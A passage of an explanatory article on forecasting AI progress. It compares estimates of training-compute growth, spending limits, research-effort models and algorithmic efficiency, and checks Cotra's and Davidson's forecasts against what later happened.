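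In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from OpenAI's data. If compute had been growing faster than anyone realised, he reasoned, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought. The growth was also harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow soon and leave AI less advanced than people hoped. He pointed out that in drug research, where spending rises much faster than results, observers treat such figures as bad news.

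Growth in training compute did slow, but not because developers ran out of money. Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was almost three years older. Both runs cost millions of dollars, far below Carey's limits. Garfinkel had expected disappointing results, but he was wrong about language, since GPT-3 was far more widely useful than the Go system DeepMind had trained with a similar amount of compute.

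Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a larger collection of 123 systems to explain much of the disagreement. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of improvement in chips, and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other systems, and compute for these large models doubled about every ten months. OpenAI's figures ended just after the large models began to appear, which made the overall trend look steeper. Sevilla and colleagues admit that the division into large and ordinary models was partly a judgement. The ten-month figure is based on only 16 models.

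By 2024, with data on more systems, Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the best summary of recent growth and the baseline for forecasts. Its November 2026 figure for leading language models is 5 times a year since 2020.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
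| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | recent trend | 5 to 6 months | 4–5× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The identity provides a check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. The older figures fit less well, since 2.4 × 1.4 is only 3.4. Some of the gap probably comes from the switch to less precise arithmetic.

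### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, a forecaster could have used these growth rates to predict when a language model would have GPT-3's training compute. GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, or 310 times as much. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, that increase takes ln 310 / ln g years.

If hardware improved 1.4 times a year and spending stayed flat, GPT-3's training compute would arrive 17 years after GPT-2, in 2036. If training compute grew 4.5 times a year, it would take 3.8 years, until late 2022. Even OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5 times a year gives mid-2021. GPT-3 actually arrived in May 2020, which means that training compute for OpenAI's language models had grown about 90-fold a year. Uncertainty about GPT-2's compute doesn't change these results much. Across the range of published estimates, the hardware-only date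 falls between 2033 and 2041, and the date at 4.5 times a year falls between spring 2022 and early 2024.

Most of the jump in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from higher spending. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla cited an estimate that GPT-2 cost around $100,000 to train. Lohn and Musser considered $4.6 million a reasonable figure for GPT-3, 46 times as much. Fifteen months of ordinary hardware progress would account for a factor of only 1.5. That leaves a factor of about 4.5 for lower-precision arithmetic, better utilisation and errors in the estimates.

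OpenAI could increase its spending so quickly because language models had been cheap compared with other AI projects. If the 2018 trend for AI as a whole had continued, the largest model of May 2020 would have used more than five times as much compute as GPT-3. Someone extrapolating from GPT-2 at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year would have expected GPT-3 two and a half years later than it came, but someone extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero would have expected it sooner. An average growth rate can't be used to predict when one company will decide to spend much more on a neglected kind of model.

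Later growth was more regular. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A forecast using a similar rate would have given the wrong date for GPT-3.

### Could companies already afford more?

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the researcher Andy Jones argued that companies could already afford to train far larger models. He called this an overhang, meaning that developers have the resources to build a much more powerful system but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible.

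Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. He thought they could easily find $1 billion for a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute if their executives came to see language models as profitable. There was probably enough text to train it, he thought, but connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might be a serious problem. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply.

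Jones expected projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 to follow within months. Nine months later he called his own argument "shrill" and accepted that events had fallen well short of it. By early 2022, the largest training run in Sevilla and colleagues' data had used only about four times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, came nearly three years after it. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, so Jones's budget was realistic for a company that had to buy the chips, though it was far more than the cost of the run itself.

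He misjudged how quickly companies would act. He concluded that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. Gwern's explanation was that OpenAI's leaders believed in the scaling hypothesis and the leaders of Google's AI groups did not.

Once ChatGPT had attracted customers, spending rose far beyond what Jones had proposed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include research and the cost of serving users, so they are not the price of a training run, but they show that Jones was right about what companies could afford. Affordability sets the earliest date at which a model could arrive, but companies may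 take years to spend the money they have.

### How long spending can grow

Lohn and Musser made the most detailed case that the growth in training compute would have to stop. They extended OpenAI's 2018 trend and priced it at Google's cloud rates. They projected that a single training run would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If cheaper chips halved prices every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

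They projected that chips would run out even sooner. By the end of 2025, one training run would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. Large models were also becoming harder to manage. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, needed 280 chips to hold a single copy, and those chips had to keep exchanging results.

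Lohn and Musser were right that the compute trend they examined would end, since Grok 4 would have needed about a thousand times as much compute to stay on it. They also concluded that developers would have to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. But compute kept growing about fivefold a year, which was slow enough for developers to afford and fast enough to transform language models. An argument that exponential growth must end is little use for forecasting the next few years unless spending is already close to the limit.

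The slower current trend would also reach this limit. MIT FutureTech calculates that the cost of training one leading model would exceed the world's GDP by 2040 if spending continued to grow as it has. Cottier and colleagues' trend of 2.4 times a year leads to the same result, raising the cost from $1 billion in early 2027 to about $100 trillion in 2040. At 3.5 times a year, the cost would reach that level in 2036. Nobody expects this to happen. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, spending must slow to a pace that AI's earnings can support, and progress will then depend more on cheaper hardware.

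One training run still costs little compared with the industry's total investment. Renting Grok 4's training compute would cost around $530 million at MIT FutureTech's price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest technology companies' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, more than a thousand times as much. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about 70% a year, which implies roughly $410 billion in 2025. These sums also pay for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and many of the chips serve customers or run advertising systems instead of training new models.

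The cost of a large cluster falls between those figures. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had cost $7 billion. The hardware cost of leading systems was doubling every year. Hardware cost is a better guide than the rental price to how much money a developer must raise to train a record-breaking model.

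Training runs can therefore keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would grow to 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

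Total investment would then become the limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports capital spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed the spare capacity, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass the world's present economic output in 2034, six years before MIT FutureTech's date for a single training run to reach that level.

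## How forecasters modelled research effort and better algorithms

Spending and chip prices determine how much compute a developer can buy, but the results depend on the methods researchers have found. Some forecasters have treated research as a series of attempts, any of which might succeed. Economists treat it as labour that produces ideas, often at a slower rate as the easy ones run out. In 2009 three researchers asked specialists how much sooner machines would pass the Turing test if the field had far more money.

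### Counting attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI became a research field, and had heard only how much effort was going into it and that it had not yet succeeded. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. That is a much higher standard than language-level capability, but the method works for any goal.

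The traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance. If each year is an attempt, the 64 failed years to 2020 give a 1/66 chance for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson let the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point:

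E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

E(p) is the chance that the next trial succeeds, 1/N is the chance for the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. The parameter v controls how quickly failures reduce the chance of success. If N is 100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/150 when v is 1, but to 1/600 when v is 0.1. Davidson mostly used v = 1, which makes the chance of success within the next m trials m/(N − 1 + n + m).

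Davidson chose 300 as his central value for N by looking at how long other ambitious projects had taken. After 64 years without success and with 16 years remaining, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. He considered his evidence for N weak and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which gives probabilities from 9% for the lowest N to 1.5% for the highest.

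In this calculation, a year counts the same whether a hundred or a hundred thousand people are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He assumed N = 300 suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11%, which produces 1% increases roughly 2.5 times as fast. The 64 past years then count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, so the chance is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

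His third definition was a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. This gave 7% if spending on a run reached $100 million by 2036 and 13% if it reached $100 billion. He raised his central figure to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when computers could rival the brain, which excludes most of the earlier failures.

Chance of AGI by the end of 2036:

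| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the definitions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8%. Compute has grown faster than his lower-spending case assumed. In that case, the largest training run could reach about 2,200 times GPT-3's compute by 2036, but Grok 4 had already reached about 1,600 times by 2025.

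The method is a useful check on the argument that sixty years of failure make success unlikely soon. With N = 300, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so anyone who thinks the chance is far lower must have other reasons. But the method would have forecast language badly. Even with the more optimistic N = 100, someone using calendar years in early 2020 would have given language-level capability a 1.8% chance of arriving in the next three years. The rule counts GPT-2 as one more failure, although it was a strong sign that success was near. Davidson knew he was leaving out evidence of how close researchers were. He expected this omission to make his near-term chances for AGI too high, but for language it makes the estimated chances far too low.

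### Producing ideas

Davidson counted percentage increases in researcher-years because discoveries tend to get harder. He took this from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which in its general form is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology. For algorithms, it can be the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a task. L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed of improvement. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If φ is below 1, steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers,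 and if it is below 0, each discovery reduces the absolute speed at which the same number of researchers make further progress.

Davidson set λ to 1 and assumed φ was below 1, because in the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

Suppose that λ is 1, the workforce is constant and algorithms are now improving at 50% a year. The gain in efficiency after ten years is:

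| | Present workforce | Twice the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 12× | 36× |
| φ = −1 | 3.3× | 4.6× |

Doubling the workforce triples the ten-year gain in the first case and increases it by only 38% in the second. In both cases, the larger workforce needs five years to get as far as the smaller one gets in ten. The time that extra researchers save depends on λ. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for the similar exponent on research investment. At that value, doubling the input speeds up work by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, so ten years of progress takes 7.6 years.

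The saving is also limited when a field is already growing. If the number of researchers has long grown at 11% a year, a field that had always been twice as large would be 6.6 years ahead, the time the smaller field takes to double. Neither λ nor φ affects this result.

Economists often estimate the two exponents together as the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). In the long run, each extra 1% of growth in research effort brings an extra r% of growth in technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the first growth rate divided by the second.

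Research effort is hard to measure, since it includes the compute used for experiments as well as researchers' time. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort grows as fast as the number of AI papers, r is about 10. If effort grows as fast as the cost of leading training runs, which rises 2.4-fold a year, r is about 1.2. AI companies don't publish the spending figures that would show how fast effort is growing.

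*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) used more careful statistical methods. Its best data came from computer chess, where it estimated r at 0.825 and found that simply dividing the growth rates probably gives much too high a figure. Its 90% intervals for other fields were wide: 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, 0.5 to 3.7 for learning by trial and error, and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation problem. For linear programming, this means doubling the research effort could eventually multiply efficiency by anything from 1.2 to 8.5. *GATE* uses a return of 1.25 for software and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in one of the numbers behind it.

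Studies of whole economies disagree just as much. The estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.02 to 1.44 for φ and from 0.1 to 0.85 for λ. The equation is therefore useful for working out what an assumption implies, but nobody has measured its exponents well enough to forecast a date with it.

### Asking specialists what money would do

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 did AI research. They gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing as well as a third-grade schoolchild, producing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans. They then gave dates for the same milestones assuming the field received an extra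 $100 billion a year.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Assuming an extra $100 billion in funding moved these dates by only a few years, but a typing error led some respondents to read $1 billion instead, which complicates the result.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article by the same team (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), gives the respondents' reasons. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several feared that a large influx of money would turn scholars into administrators, and some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure. They favoured modest grants for many groups with different approaches. The survey team thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents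 would have been the first to benefit from more funding.

GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute, three-party test in 2025, between the group's 10% and 50% dates. By that test, the group's median date of 2040 was fifteen years too late, even though AI Impacts thought that people at such a conference were probably unusually optimistic. But when respondents asked, the survey team had told them to imagine a one-hour conversation, so 2040 may prove more accurate for the test some of them had in mind. One respondent predicted that a machine might pass the third-grade test through advances in language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child.

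The answers about money look worse in hindsight, because respondents expected it to pay for researchers more than for computation. At BlueGene/L's price, $100 billion would have bought about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4's training used. But respondents were right that the field still needed ideas, since the transformer, the neural network design behind all the GPT models, did not exist until 2017.

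### Measuring better algorithms

The results of research are easier to measure than the effort behind them. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at recognising images as a fixed standard, retrained later designs until each reached it, and counted the FLOP required. By 2019 the best design needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, because it went through the training images 1/22 as many times and each pass took half the computation. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

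The factor of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown still thought they had probably underestimated progress, because their method measures only the gains made after someone first achieves the standard and ignores the ideas that made that possible.

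For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law. In their version, the number of parameters N and the amount of text D each get a bonus that grows with the year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

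Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective amount of each resource. In the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold in the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth.

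The researchers were cautious about the estimated 22,000-fold gain because no comparison in their data showed a gain that large. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Developers tended to adopt new methods and bigger computers together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The combined gain over an LSTM, the main design for language before the transformer, was only 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate effects would give 21.7-fold. The total stayed below 100-fold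 even when they included other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested.

Their explanation was that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023, they estimated a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from Hoffmann's better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and 2.6 from everything else they counted, which multiply to about 3,400. The first two factors depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

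The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But small developers have clearly gained from new algorithms much more slowly than the headline rate.

The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same technique for activating only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Because the series involves no new inventions, the apparent progress comes entirely from building larger models.

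More recent estimates of algorithmic progress remain uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared Meta's LLaMA models with newer ones and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 5 a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. With LLaMA 2 as the baseline, the factor was 4 and the interval was 1 to 10, where 1 would mean no progress. The paper had too little data to test whether the rate depended on scale.

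### Why a single rate misleads

| Task | Reduction in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 44× | 7 years | 16 months |
| Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Predicting text | 22,000× (extrapolated) | 2014–2023 | 8 months |
| Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The figures for Go and Dota each measure one team's improvements to its own recent systems. A team that has just made something work for the first time has usually left easy improvements to be made, so progress is fastest at the start. The transformer improved translation, but it came too late to explain most of the early progress on images.

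Researchers also tend to measure progress on popular tasks that are going well. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms in which only 30 to 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others barely improved. All of these rates also depend on effort. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion a year between 2012 and 2018, and progress might have been slower without it.

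A forecaster who assumes a single rate of algorithmic progress can be badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI relied mainly on the image-recognition result and assumed gains of about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later Epoch AI estimate of 200% a year. Over ten years, algorithms would improve 14-fold at the first rate and 59,000-fold at the second.

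How much the choice matters depends on what compute is doing. Suppose a capability requires a million times more effective compute than developers have today:

| Halving time from better algorithms | Training compute grows 4.5× a year | Training compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4.4 years | 8 years |
| 8 months | 5.4 years | 13 years |
| 14 months | 6.6 years | 23 years |

The three halving times come from the estimate and interval that Ho and colleagues reported. If compute grows quickly, the forecast dates differ by only about two years across that range. If compute stays flat, they differ by fifteen years, and even the latest date is probably too early. Most of the gains behind these rates came from methods that work better at larger scale, so a forecaster who assumes flat compute can't also assume that algorithms would have kept improving at the same pace.

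## Models that combined compute, spending and algorithms

Around 2020, forecasters began to estimate how much compute a powerful AI system would need, then combine projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to work out when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential of these models, usually called Biological Anchors. She worked on it from about May 2019, three months after GPT-2 appeared, to July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020.

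Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by making economic growth about ten times as fast. Her median date was about 2050. This is a far higher standard than writing and conversing like a literate person, so GPT-4's arrival in 2023 does not make her forecast wrong. But she drew some of her evidence from language models, and enough time has passed to check her projections of compute, spending and algorithms.

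### The compute requirement

Cotra started by asking how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the six answers she considered.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate of the brain's speed, this is about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this figure was far too low, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because the figure implied that AI systems of 2020 were already close to transformative. Her adjusted median was 10^28 FLOP.

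The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. This gave about 10^41 FLOP.

Three neural network anchors assume that the model would run at about the brain's speed and learn the way neural networks do. Their formula is:

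training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words, the amount a person reads in a second. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, since larger models need more data. The middle term, the horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a business might not get feedback on a decision for months.

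Nobody knew which horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
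| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights were her judgement. Together they put the median requirement at about 10^35 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

Cotra's model covers language in its short-horizon anchor. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that this anchor assumes each data point takes very little computation, as in language modelling. The anchor describes something like GPT-3 with 300 million times the training compute. Cotra gave it a weight of only 15%, because she thought transformative work would probably require learning from much slower feedback.

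Anyone who took that anchor as the requirement for language would have been far too pessimistic. GPT-4 reached an ordinary literate standard with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold each year since 2020, that was equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP with 2020 methods, a thirtieth of the lifetime anchor's median and about 1/300,000 of the short-horizon anchor's. The unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP would have been a better guide to language, though Cotra had good reasons to reject it for the question she was asking.

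### When someone could afford it

Cotra then projected how much computation the largest training run could use. She assumed that the run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of American GDP, a ceiling she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that amount would double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

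A rough calculation shows why these numbers lead to about 2050. By then a dollar would buy 1,024 times as much as in 2025, or 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and at 3% growth a year, 1% of it would be about $510 billion in 2050. The largest run would therefore use:

5.1 × 10^11 dollars × 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar = 2.1 × 10^32 FLOP

This run would need algorithms about 500 times as efficient as those of 2020 to match a 10^35 FLOP run using 2020 methods. The compute required for a given result would have to halve nine times in thirty years, which is slightly slower than her assumed pace and leaves some room for her limits.

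Cotra's full model used the whole range of requirements instead of the median. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra suspected that the early probabilities were too high, because of obstacles such as regulation, and that the later ones were too low, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

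She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. The newest chips were two to three times as powerful as those she had used for reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's top speed instead of a third. Together these raised her estimate for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That was probably an overcorrection, since MIT FutureTech's price for renting an H100 in 2026 works out at 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

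### Davidson's feedback loops

Cotra's model assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at set rates, however useful AI becomes. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, replaced these rates with an equation economists use for research effort. In this model, more spending on research brings faster progress, and spending rises as people see what AI can do.

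Davidson's other main change was to model AI as doing part of the work before it could do all of it. He divided the economy's mental work into tasks and weighted each by what people earned doing it in 2020. He counted a task as automatable if a business could profitably hand it to AI within a year. His best guess was that AI able to do all of these tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

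Language models provided part of the evidence for that guess. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates that GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Davidson thought, very roughly, that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them. This implied a gap of five orders of magnitude in effective compute, which he cut to four because newer scaling laws made better use of compute. Comparisons with animals suggested a smaller gap. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', so if that difference is enough to get from 20% to 100%, one or two orders of magnitude might be enough for AI. But AI finds some tasks much easier than others, which would widen the gap, and he said he wouldn't be surprised by anything from one to eight orders of magnitude.

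The time to cross the gap is its size divided by the growth rate. At the rate Cotra assumed, 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross. Davidson expected two kinds of feedback to shorten that time.

- **Investment.** AI that could do 20% of mental work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while spending on hardware research was around $100 billion and on AI software research around $20 billion. Investors would have a strong reason to spend more. Chip factories take years to build, so at first most of the extra compute would come from using a larger share of the world's chips in one training run, up to about 10%.
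- **Automated research.** If AI did 20% of the tasks in AI research, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and at 40% about 1.8 times. In simulations, this feedback cut the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson gave even odds that the crossing would take less than three years. He called his estimates of investment and growth "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He set the requirement for AI that could do all mental work at 10^36 FLOP, ten times Cotra's figure for transformative AI, because he thought doing all mental work was harder. His dates were still earlier than hers. Scott Alexander, who reviewed both forecasts on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, says the median moved from 2053 in Cotra's forecast to 2043 in Davidson's.

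The feedback that Davidson modelled, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, had little effect on when language models arrived. In 2023 he judged that existing AI could not readily do even 1% of the economy's tasks. Human work and money produced GPT-4, and earlier models contributed very little.

### Assumed and observed growth

Alexander attributes the late dates to Cotra and Davidson's expectation that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in February 2025, puts the original assumption at about 2.5-fold and the observed rate at about 12-fold.

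According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each doubled about every two and a half years after 2025 in Cotra's model. Together they multiplied effective compute by 2^(3/2.5), or 2.3, each year, rather than by 3.6 or 2.5. Once spending reached its ceiling, the annual growth factor fell to 1.8.

Davidson's settings can produce either of the other two numbers. Crox lists them as yearly growth of 19% in the share of the world's output spent on chips, 55% in the share of those chips used for the largest run, and 3% in the world economy. Together, these multiply compute by 1.9 a year. Software research adds a factor of about 1.24, which brings the total to 2.4, close to Crox's figure, without counting better hardware. If hardware price-performance also doubles every two and a half years, and the percentages are continuous growth rates, as they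 are elsewhere in Davidson's work, the total is 3.6. The two reviewers therefore probably disagree about whether to count hardware and how to compound the growth. No single rate fits Davidson's model for long, because growth in physical compute drops to about 25% a year once the largest run uses a tenth of the world's chips, around 2029.

The observed rates are easier to reconcile, because they differ only in the figure used for compute. Both reviewers took their data from Epoch AI and used a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Alexander multiplied that by 3.6 for compute, about what the separate trends in spending and hardware imply. Direct measurements of training compute show growth of 4 to 5 times a year, and Crox used the low end, 4.

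The choice of rate makes a large difference. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's requirement at twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of g a year, crossing it takes 12 / log10 g years:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Whose figure | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Cotra's assumption after 2025 | 33 | 2053 |
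| 2.5× | Davidson's assumption, by Crox's account | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | Both assumptions, by Alexander's account | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | Observed, by Alexander's account | 12 | 2032 |
| 12× | Observed, by Crox's account | 11 | 2031 |

A rate of 3.6 would have put Cotra's median in the early 2040s, which is another sign that it was not hers.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute up to 2025 was much more accurate than these rates suggest. She expected a billion dollars of spending at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. The match was partly luck, since the run cost around half what she expected and the hardware delivered correspondingly more compute per dollar. She correctly predicted a rapid rise until 2025, but the sharp slowdown she predicted afterwards had not happened by late 2026. She also underestimated algorithmic progress throughout.

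### How the 2025 update reached 2030

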